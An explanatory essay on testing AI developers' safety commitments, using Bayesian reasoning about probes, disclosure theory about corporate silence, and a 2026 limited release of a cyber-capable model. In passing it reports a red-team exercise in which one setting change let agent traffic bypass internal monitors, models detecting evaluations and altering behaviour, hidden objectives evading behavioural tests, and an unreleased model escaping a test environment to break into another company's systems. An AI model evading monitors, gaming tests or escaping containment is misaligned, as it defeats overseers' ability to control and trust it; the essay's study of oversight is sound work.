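# Testing AI developers' safety commitments through limited probes and deployments, and reading refusal and silence

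## What a limited test of a safety commitment can show

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer or a state that it will do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have promised governments and the public that they will test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, guard it against theft, and hold it back if they cannot control its risks. Outsiders can rarely check directly whether the companies do so. Governments, journalists, researchers and rival laboratories therefore use probes, which are small tests meant to show whether a developer is keeping a commitment. For example, they might put dangerous questions to a chatbot or examine a new model for a week before its launch. A probe seldom settles whether the developer is keeping its commitment. Its value depends on the wording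 of the commitment, what the tester can see and, most of all, how often a developer that had broken the commitment would have passed anyway.

### Pledges, frameworks and access agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House that they would carry out internal and external security testing before release. They also said they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) gives the full text. Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety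 frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the wording. The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it is voluntary and has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

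A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The evaluation nonprofit METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. An access agreement lets an outside body test a developer's model before release. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements with CAISI, and participation is voluntary for all five developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

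### Four levels of verifiability

Verifiability is how well an outsider with a given level of access could tell a kept commitment from a broken one. It varies greatly between commitments, even within a single document.

Users can check some commitments themselves. If a company has promised that its chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, anyone with an account can test this by asking. Promises to publish can also be checked. The 2023 signatories said they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and a reader can see whether a report exists. Other people can repeat these checks in case the first tester made a mistake.

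A promise to have a model evaluated before release requires an evaluator with access to it. The evaluators know which model they received, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off (developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed). Everyone else has to rely on what the evaluators or the developer report. Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so they see little of the systems and practices that surround the model inside the company, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

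Some commitments concern conduct that only people inside the company can observe. One 2023 pledge was to limit access to model weights to employees whose jobs require it. A chatbot's answers are the same whether fifty employees can copy its weights or five thousand, so questioning the chatbot can't test that pledge. An exercise in March 2026 showed what inside access adds. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working within the company. Changing a single setting was enough to relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors. Charnock and colleagues, who describe the exercise, quote METR as saying that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

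This kind of verification quickly becomes labor-intensive. Suppose a developer promises to follow a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), checking that promise in the near term would probably require something like inspectors reading the code, because the technical substitutes are immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that some checks would also miss large deployments that their operators never make public, such as disinformation farms.

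The last group consists of promises that apply only if a certain condition is met. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Until the condition is met, outsiders cannot tell whether a company means such a promise. The company may also drop the promise before then. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

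An outsider can check some of a company's preparation for a pause, such as whether it has published its thresholds and named the people who decide. It is harder to find out whether a threshold has been crossed. Charnock and colleagues discuss reviews that start when a set event occurs, such as a large jump in capability or the failure of a safety control, and they observe that many of these events will be visible only to the developer. The evaluator then depends on the developer to report events that would oblige the developer to act.

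Legislation does not solve the problem. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the access that seven laws, guidelines and treaties, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, implicitly assume with the access that outside evaluators ordinarily get. For none of the seven was ordinary access enough to verify every claim in the text. The comparison depends on their judgement of what counts as ordinary access, though they report that the overall result holds when they recode the doubtful cases.

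### Weighing a pass against a failure

Whatever the level, the inference from a probe has the same form. Bayes' rule, written with odds, is

odds of compliance after the test = odds of compliance before the test × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the developer keeps its commitment, divided by the probability of the same result if the developer breaks it.

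Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a developer complies, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Suppose also that a compliant developer passes the probe 95% of the time (it sometimes fails through bad luck or a tester's error) and a non-compliant one passes 60% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, which raises the odds to 3.69 and the probability to about 79%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, which cuts the odds to 0.29 and the probability to about 23%.

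So the pass moved the observer's estimate by nine percentage points and the failure moved it by forty-seven. The observer already expected a pass with a probability of 84.5%, and a result that people expect cannot change their minds much. Someone who began at 30% would go to about 40% after a pass and 5% after a failure. Two observers who disagree about a company can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and arguing about that ratio is usually more productive.

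The result in this example depends mostly on the 60% chance that a non-compliant developer would pass, a figure nobody knows in real cases. If that chance were only 30%, the same pass would raise belief in the developer's compliance from 70% to 88%. If it were 95%, the same as for a compliant developer, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the pass would leave that belief unchanged. Testers can estimate the figure for some probes. For example, they can estimate how often an unprotected chatbot would refuse a set of questions by putting them to a model without the safeguard. No comparable experiment exists for the security of model weights, so the figure there is a guess.

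### Announced and covert tests

Passing a test is weaker evidence of compliance if the developer knew about the test in advance. If the non-compliant developer in the example could prepare for the probe and so pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A pass would then raise belief that the developer is compliant from 70% to only about 71%.

Advance notice also changes how strongly a failure indicates noncompliance, depending on who prepares. If the compliant developer carries on as before, a failure is weaker evidence than it would be in a covert test, which the tested party does not know is taking place. If the compliant developer also uses the notice to fix small faults, and then passes 99% of the time, a failure is stronger evidence than in a covert test.

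| Test, starting from 70% | Compliant developer passes | Non-compliant developer passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Announced, only the non-compliant developer prepares | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Announced, both prepare | 99% | 90% | 72% | 19% |

In both announced versions, a pass is by far the more likely outcome, but it has lost nearly all its value as evidence. Repeating the test helps little. Five independent passes in the covert test would raise the observer's confidence that the developer is complying from 70% to 96%, while five in an announced test where only the non-compliant developer prepares would raise it to just 75%.

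Preparation need not involve fraud. Charnock and colleagues mention that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave, and they note that unannounced inspections are standard practice in nuclear safeguards and in food and drug manufacturing. They see costs too, since a company may have to vet inspectors and free up staff at short notice, or even interrupt a training run. Surprise also adds little where the developer could not easily have altered the thing under inspection. A different distortion arises when the developer chooses the moment, because it may be readier to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. An observer who hears only about the reviews that took place should then treat a clean one with more reserve. (What to make of a refused review is a separate question, since silence can be informative under some conditions.)

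Covert tests are easiest to run where they are least needed. A tester with an ordinary account can question a chatbot without telling its developer, which is how the US Government Accountability Office could test public chatbots undercover. A tester who needs access to an unreleased model, or needs to work inside the company, has to ask, which alerts the developer. Another concern, which evaluators described to NPR, is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

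### What a clean run of trials rules out

Many probes consist of repeated trials, and often none of them turns up a failure. Let p be the true rate at which the system fails and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, and each is a random draw from the situations that the commitment covers, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. A tester can ask how high p would have to be for a clean run to be a one-in-twenty event. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

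p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above this value would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the value is a 95% upper bound. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

With four clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 53%. A system that fails half the time could produce that record without extraordinary luck. Thirty clean trials lower the bound to 9.5%, and three hundred lower it to 1%. Even at 1%, a chatbot that receives a million relevant requests a day could fail ten thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten thousand would take about thirty thousand clean trials. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test has not ruled out the higher rates.

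The conditions behind the formula seldom hold. Trials are independent only if the result of one doesn't help predict the next, and testers often violate this condition by running a few prompts many times. If a tester runs ten prompts thirty times each, and repeated runs of a prompt always give the same result, the three hundred trials count as only ten, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Random sampling is even rarer, because nobody has a list of all the requests people will make of a model next year. Testers instead use questions they happened to think of. These may be easier than real use, or much harder if the testers looked for weak spots, and the bound applies only to requests like the ones they tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that results carry over beyond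 the specific settings of a test. Misuse makes this worse, because a person who wants a dangerous answer rewords the request until something works. The average failure rate then matters less than whether any wording succeeds.

### What the wording of a promise allows

How much a test result shows depends on what the developer promised. If the promise is "Our model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent," one verified failure refutes it, but even a thousand passes do not prove it. If the claim is "We evaluated this model before release," a single authentic record confirms it, but the lack of a public record does not refute it. "We take reasonable measures to prevent misuse" is a claim about effort. Reasonable measures can fail, so one bad answer is weak evidence against the claim at most. To test it properly, an outsider would have to examine the measures and have some standard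 of what is reasonable.

The White House accord of 2026 shows how close the two types can be. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' agreement to "implement robust internal controls" meant to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies have promised to have controls, but a hurried reader will take this as a promise that the models will not hack anything. If a model does break into someone's server, the company can answer, consistently with the wording, that its controls were robust and that this attack got past them.

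Question-and-answer testing is weakest for checking claims that a hidden property is absent, such as a developer's claim that its model has no concealed objective. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot support such a claim, because a model that hides the property during the test produces the same record as a model that never had it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many trials are run. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for other claims, such as the presence of a capability or a bound on bias. For hidden properties they want evidence from inside the model, and they cite an experiment in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A flag was at least 95 times as probable on a deceptive response as on an honest one. This is far better evidence than a questionnaire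 yields, but it comes from constructed scenarios, and independent verifiers usually lack the access needed to run the method. Seth and Sankarapu do not think that research on the insides of models is mature enough to verify such claims on its own.

Vague wording limits a test in a different way, because the observer can't tell what would count as a breach. The Seoul commitments contain the phrase "as appropriate" four times. Signatories commit without qualification to assess risks before deployment, but they commit only "as appropriate" to assess them before and during training and to consider the results of outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues collect similar hedges from company frameworks. OpenAI's provides for work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's provide for external evaluation "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier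 Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that "As necessities dictate, we may also provide" unredacted documents to vetted outsiders. A developer that never provided them would still be complying. An observer can't apply Bayes' rule to such a commitment, because the rule requires the probability of each result if the commitment is broken, and no conduct would count as breaking it.

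A company can also make a firm promise to test without specifying what the tests will involve. The 2023 pledge to test before release named no common set of tests or benchmarks, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out at the time, and the 2026 accord likewise specifies no single testing method. A company could literally keep such a promise by running one trivial test.

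Evaluation methods are still new, which justifies revising a commitment more than it justifies wording it loosely. A company bound to a test written in 2023 might now be running a useless one to keep its word, and the Seoul signatories gave the evolving state of the science as their reason for leaving their approaches open to change. But a company can commit to a definite test and revise it in public. Outsiders must then establish which version was in force before they can check the commitment. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared in December 2025 was 2.2, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

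Anyone testing a vague pledge has to supply the missing standard. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on the 2023 pledges, supplies one for the pledge on access to model weights. Its indicator gives a company credit only if it specifically limits access to the weights to authorized staff who need them for their role. Restrictions that cover only data or code do not count. The indicator is clear enough to apply, but it is the researchers' own interpretation, and a company that falls short can reply that it promised something else. The drafters at Seoul seem to have foreseen this difficulty, at least for thresholds. They wrote in a note that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", though their text lets each company set its own thresholds.

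## When silence is bad news and when it is not

When an AI developer refuses a request for access or information, ignores it, or gives an empty answer, this is often weaker evidence of bad results than observers tend to assume. They reason that a developer with good results would have published them. Economists call the precise version of this argument unravelling: if disclosure is free and truthful, everyone but the worst discloses, so silence reveals the worst. AI developers often don't meet the assumptions behind this result, and occasionally their silence is no evidence at all. In simple cases, an observer can calculate how much weaker the evidence is.

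### The unravelling argument

Suppose each developer's safety work has a score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score. It can publish proof of that score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false score, and it wants the public to think as well of it as possible. The public knows how the scores are distributed but not which developer has which score.

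If the public took a silent developer to be average, it would assume a score of 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Only those below 50 would stay silent, and their average is 25. Once the public realises this, developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too, which lowers the average of the silent developers to 12.5. After six rounds the average is below 1.

The rounds help explain the result, but it can be derived in one step without them. Let T be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. Everyone below T keeps quiet, so the public values a silent developer at T/2. A developer at T is therefore indifferent only if T = T/2, so T = 0.

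Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who also published a version in 1981. The buyer is just as suspicious of vague statements. If the salesman claims that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Similarly, if a developer says that its model stayed below a danger threshold but gives no figure, a reader could infer that it wasn't far below.

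The argument that silence is bad news depends on five conditions: disclosure is no burden to the sender, nobody can fake it, the audience knows that the sender holds the evidence, the audience interprets silence sceptically, and the sender cares what the audience thinks. A developer may not care if the questions come from a small research group that none of its customers has heard of.

The assumption that nobody can fake a disclosure is already doubtful for AI developers' safety results. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that in finance, an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit may keep disclosures truthful. Outsiders have less assurance with AI. Of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM had released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. If a developer can publish a flattering figure that nobody can check, publication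 is weaker evidence of safety, so a developer that publishes nothing looks less bad by comparison.

### When disclosure has a cost

Now suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because rivals learn something from it. Smith traces this version of the model to work by Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983. A developer at the threshold gets T − 10 if it publishes and T/2 if it keeps quiet, so

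T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20

Developers that score below 20 stay silent, and their average score is 10. A developer that scores 15 would be left with 5 after publishing, so it stays silent and lets the public assume 10. A developer that scores 25 would be left with 15, so it publishes.

For any cost c up to 50, the threshold is 2c and the average value of silent developers is c. With a cost of 30, developers worth less than 60 stay silent, and their average value is 30. With a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes and the public learns nothing from silence. The observer therefore has to ask what the disclosure in question would have cost. Confirming that a test took place costs a developer far less than publishing its questions, so a refusal to confirm is worse news than a refusal to publish.

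The precision of the evidence matters too. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's that the disclosure threshold is lower when information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more. By that logic, a developer that withholds a rough estimate of how far its model would help a novice build a weapon arouses less suspicion than one that withholds a precise measurement.

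A common criticism of this model is that it assumes the same cost for every firm. In practice the cost may fall mainly on good results or mainly on bad ones, and this can reverse the inference. Suppose that publishing costs 30 points, but only for developers below 50, because a bad result invites lawsuits. All of them keep quiet, everyone else publishes, and the silent developers average 25. Now suppose that publishing costs 60 points, but only for developers above 70, because rivals would copy what they do well. Developers above 70 and below about 47 then keep quiet, and together they average about 47, barely below the average for all developers. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with the same pattern, in which a firm fears that good news will provoke another party to act against it and discloses only moderate results.

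### When there may be no evidence

The audience may also be unsure whether the sender has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not change the firm's later earnings. The need to protect trade secrets can't explain this. His answer is that investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

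Let p be the chance that a developer has no evidence about its score, and suppose that it can't prove this. Such developers are average, at 50. The silent now include all of them, plus the developers who have evidence of a score below T. Publishing is free again, so a developer at the threshold is indifferent when T equals the average score of everyone who is silent:

T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

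The top line adds up the scores of the two groups and the bottom line counts them. If developers have evidence only half the time, p is 0.5 and the equation reduces to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41. If they have it 80% of the time, p is 0.2, the equation becomes T² + 50T − 2,500 = 0, and T is about 31. For any p, the solution is

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

Because of the square root, even a small doubt has a large effect. A 5% chance that the developer has no evidence raises the public's estimate of a silent developer from 0 to 18.

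| Situation | Who keeps quiet | Average score of the silent | Share of the silent who hold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, evidence certain | Only developers at 0 | 0 | All |
| Disclosure costs 10 | Everyone below 20 | 10 | All |
| Disclosure costs 30 | Everyone below 60 | 30 | All |
| Disclosure costs 50 or more | Everyone | 50 | All |
| 5% have no evidence | These, and the rest below 18 | 18 | 78% |
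| 20% have no evidence | These, and the rest below 31 | 31 | 55% |
| 50% have no evidence | These, and the rest below 41 | 41 | 29% |

The last column shows the chance that a silent developer is hiding something. When half of developers have no evidence, 71% of the silent ones have nothing to show. The other 29% are hiding evidence, and they are rated 41 although their true average is only 21.

In these figures, developers without evidence count as average, which is generous. A developer may have skipped a test because it expected a bad result. If untested developers averaged 30 instead of 50, and half of all developers were untested, silent developers would average about 26.

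Smith suggests a rough way to choose between the two models. The cost of disclosure is the likelier explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, but when outsiders can't tell whether managers have it, that doubt may explain the silence. A developer that has promised to test every major model before release has told the public that it will have evidence. If it later keeps quiet, it can't easily benefit from doubt about whether the evidence exists. Having run no test would explain the silence without implying that the model is unsafe, but it would break the promise.

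An audience can also know that a developer has evidence without knowing how much. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Suppose a developer publishes the best three of ten results, and the lowest of the three is 80. If each score was independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the other seven should average about 40. A reader can correct for the missing results only after learning that there were ten in total.

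Readers of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, could not have been suspicious of missing scores because they did not know that any were missing. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the ranking's operators let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points.

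Some developers may be unable to prove what they know, particularly about what they will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models two states, one of which is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. That state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The other state sees only a signal and must decide whether to start a preventive war. No document could prove the first state's intentions, so unravelling never begins. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a simulation of AI companies, evaluators and regulators, sketches one remedy in which a company commits to a future level of safety work and a regulator later checks and penalises any shortfall. Until the check, the company can still promise too much or too little.

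Silence can be normal even when the facts already exist, if outsiders learn them only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between AI firms in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, once the firm deploys them. During the lag, outsiders can't tell a firm that is far ahead from one that has stalled, and an observer who asks about an unreleased model should expect silence from both.

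### Audiences that are not sceptical enough

The argument so far assumes that the public reasons perfectly from what it knows. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. In their laboratory game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or its absence. Both players also reported their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for an imperfectly sceptical audience. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient, and on average they judged the receivers correctly. Many receivers thought too well of silent senders unless they got repeated feedback.

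A small change to the model shows what this leniency is worth. Suppose that a third of the public always assumes a silent developer is average, while everyone else reasons correctly, and that a developer cares about the average opinion of it. At the threshold,

T = (1/3)(50) + (2/3)(T/2), which gives T = 25

Disclosure is free here and every developer has evidence, yet all developers below 25 stay silent. These silent developers deserve an average reputation of 12.5 but have one of 25. The credulous third of the public is harmed because it overestimates them by 37.5 points on average.

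Receivers in the experiment became more sceptical with repeated feedback, but people who follow AI safety get little feedback. Someone who trusts a silent AI developer may never find out what the developer knew, whereas a buyer who trusts an unlabelled food can read the label once the law requires one.

Food labels also provide evidence from real markets. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how people choose AI systems whose quality they can't observe, reviews research on nutrition labelling. When labels were voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to use them and makers of less healthy ones often didn't. Mandatory labels then shifted demand. This suggests shoppers hadn't been fully sceptical of unlabelled products, since otherwise they would have learned little from the new labels and demand should hardly have moved. The study predicts the same problem in AI, where developers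 can choose what to include in a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits.

In other settings, companies volunteer more than these models predict. Smith cites 2020 research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma on earnings forecasts, which found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers announce bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear being sued for having kept quiet. Similarly, if an AI developer has published unflattering test results before, an observer has less reason to assume that it is hiding bad results the next time it stays silent.

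### Reasons for a developer's silence

The most common reason for silence is commercial. Smith describes a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina of companies' conference calls with investors. Managers sometimes refused to answer questions that asked for amounts of money, places or times, which the researchers attributed to reluctance to reveal proprietary information. An AI developer has similar reasons to withhold its training methods or the details of a safeguard that works. Those reasons don't apply to a yes-or-no question about whether it finished testing a model before release.

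Security can also be a good reason for silence. When a software maker discloses a flaw, its update protects only the users who install it, while attackers can use the disclosure to reconstruct the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how developers should release AI systems with dangerous uses, describes this problem but argues that as AI makes searching for flaws almost effortless, attackers will find them with or without a disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise draws on experience in computer security to argue that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, and that coordinated disclosure of flaws can make systems safer. Security still justifies withholding the details of an unfixed weakness, but it is a poor reason for refusing to say whether anyone has looked for weaknesses.

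Silence on legal advice is harder to classify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and that only four of the 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. It observes that capability results help to sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Yet companies do publish terms of use, which can help them in court. *SpecEval* (2025) cites a count in which 12 of 14 developers disclosed which behaviours they permit, restrict or prohibit in their models, but only eight disclosed whether they enforce those rules. Few published detailed specifications, and the paper gives fear of liability as one possible reason. Silence tells an observer nothing about a company if its lawyer advises every client to publish nothing, but it may be a response to the results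 if the lawyer read them before advising silence.

Governments can reduce this cost through safe-harbour rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes rules that can give a lower penalty or immunity to a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. In the model above, cutting the cost of disclosure from 30 to 10 leads every developer between 20 and 60 to publish. Those who stay silent then average 10 instead of 30, so their silence is worse news than before.

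Some silences have mundane causes. A small developer may have nobody free to compile an answer, and a questionnaire may sit unread at a press desk. A staff shortage has the same effect as any other obstacle to disclosure, but the observer can check that explanation against how much the developer publishes elsewhere. A company that issues a long report on its model's coding skills in the same week probably had time to write a sentence on safety testing. An outsider, such as a court, business partner or government, may also have told the developer to keep quiet. If that instruction applied regardless of the results, the silence carries no information about them.

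There are fewer guilty reasons for silence. The developer may have run the test and disliked the result, run it only after release, or never run it despite having promised to. It may also have avoided a test so that it would have nothing to disclose. In any of these cases, the company could still truthfully say that it doesn't discuss security or that its lawyers advised against answering. The observer needs to estimate how often developers that keep their commitments would be silent in the same circumstances. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a developer complies and thinks 80% of non-compliant developers would ignore the request. If only 5% of compliant developers would ignore it, silence cuts the observer's confidence to 13%. If 40% would, perhaps because the request was long and came from a stranger, confidence falls only to 54%.

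### Policies of never answering

A developer can try to make its silence uninformative by refusing all requests of a certain type. If it would have stayed silent whether its results were good or bad, the likelihood ratio of any single silence is 1, and the observer should keep its prior opinion. Such a policy can appeal even to a developer with nothing to hide. With a disclosure cost of 10, four developers in five publish, which lowers the average developer's payoff by 8 points. The public's opinion averages 50 across all developers either way. A developer that doesn't yet know its score can therefore expect 42 points if it decides case by case, and 50 if it commits never to disclose. Smith notes that a firm in this model would prefer that commitment.

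Keeping to the policy is the difficult part. Once the developer learns that its score is 90, publishing would leave it with 80 points, while staying silent, as the policy requires, would leave it with only 50. But if it publishes every score above 80, the public will take its silence to mean a score of 40 on average instead of 50, because people know it would have disclosed anything higher.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a formal example of this problem, in which an AI system tries to help a defender against an attacker. The AI knows whether the defender is strong or weak. If the defender is strong, the AI gains by proving it publicly, because the attacker's best response is then to stay away. An attacker who hears nothing can therefore infer that the defender is weak. On average over the two cases, the defender can end up worse off than without an informed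 helper. According to the paper, the AI could avoid this harm by committing to uninformative communication before it learns the defender's strength. Deciding to be silent afterwards doesn't work, because the attacker knows that the AI would have spoken if the defender were strong.

An observer should find out when a developer adopted its no-comment policy and whether the developer has followed it when the news was good. If the developer announced the policy after an awkward question arrived, it may have chosen the policy already knowing the answer. A company that says it never comments on security reviews but issues a press release when one goes well is not following its policy. The observer should also check which topics the policy covers. A developer may reasonably publish capability scores and decline every question about security, as long as that includes questions whose answers would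 make it look good.

A consistent policy of silence protects a developer only against inferences from a single silence. Observers can still ask why it chose that policy when rivals with similar secrets and legal advice answer the same questions. The choice may itself be informative, because a developer gains more from promising never to disclose results if it expects them to be bad. The policy also doesn't excuse a developer that has already promised to publish. Its silence shows that it has not kept that promise, even if observers can't tell whether the unpublished results were good or bad.

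## Limited releases as tests: GPT-6 Astra in 2026

In a limited release, a developer makes a model available to a small, chosen group before, or instead of, the general public. In September 2026 OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-6 Astra, a model it considered capable enough of cyberattacks to fall under the strictest rules of its safety framework. Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI published a safety report, as it had promised, and could try the safeguards on ordinary requests. They learned much less about whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and they had little evidence beyond the company's word that it had slowed development as its framework required. Later that month OpenAI withheld the next version of Astra. This was better evidence of its intentions because it meant giving up sales, but nobody outside the company could repeat the tests behind the decision.

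### What OpenAI promised for its Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

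OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises them during development too, whether or not it plans a release. It will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The framework contains no such standard. It lists the security practices OpenAI requires for High models and gives examples of safeguards, which OpenAI says are not a definitive checklist. In April 2025 the company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

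The test of adequacy is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model meets this test. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections of the 2025 text generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

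OpenAI used to say that it would release no model above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but under the new text it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework attaches conditions to this exception, including a public acknowledgement. When OpenAI announced Astra, it relied on the strength of its safeguards rather than on the exception.

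### From the August warning to the September release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow development until it had the right safeguards.

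OpenAI was already dealing with an incident from July, when another of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework.

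On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also discloses that the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August and now judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by other defenders through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for vetted security specialists.

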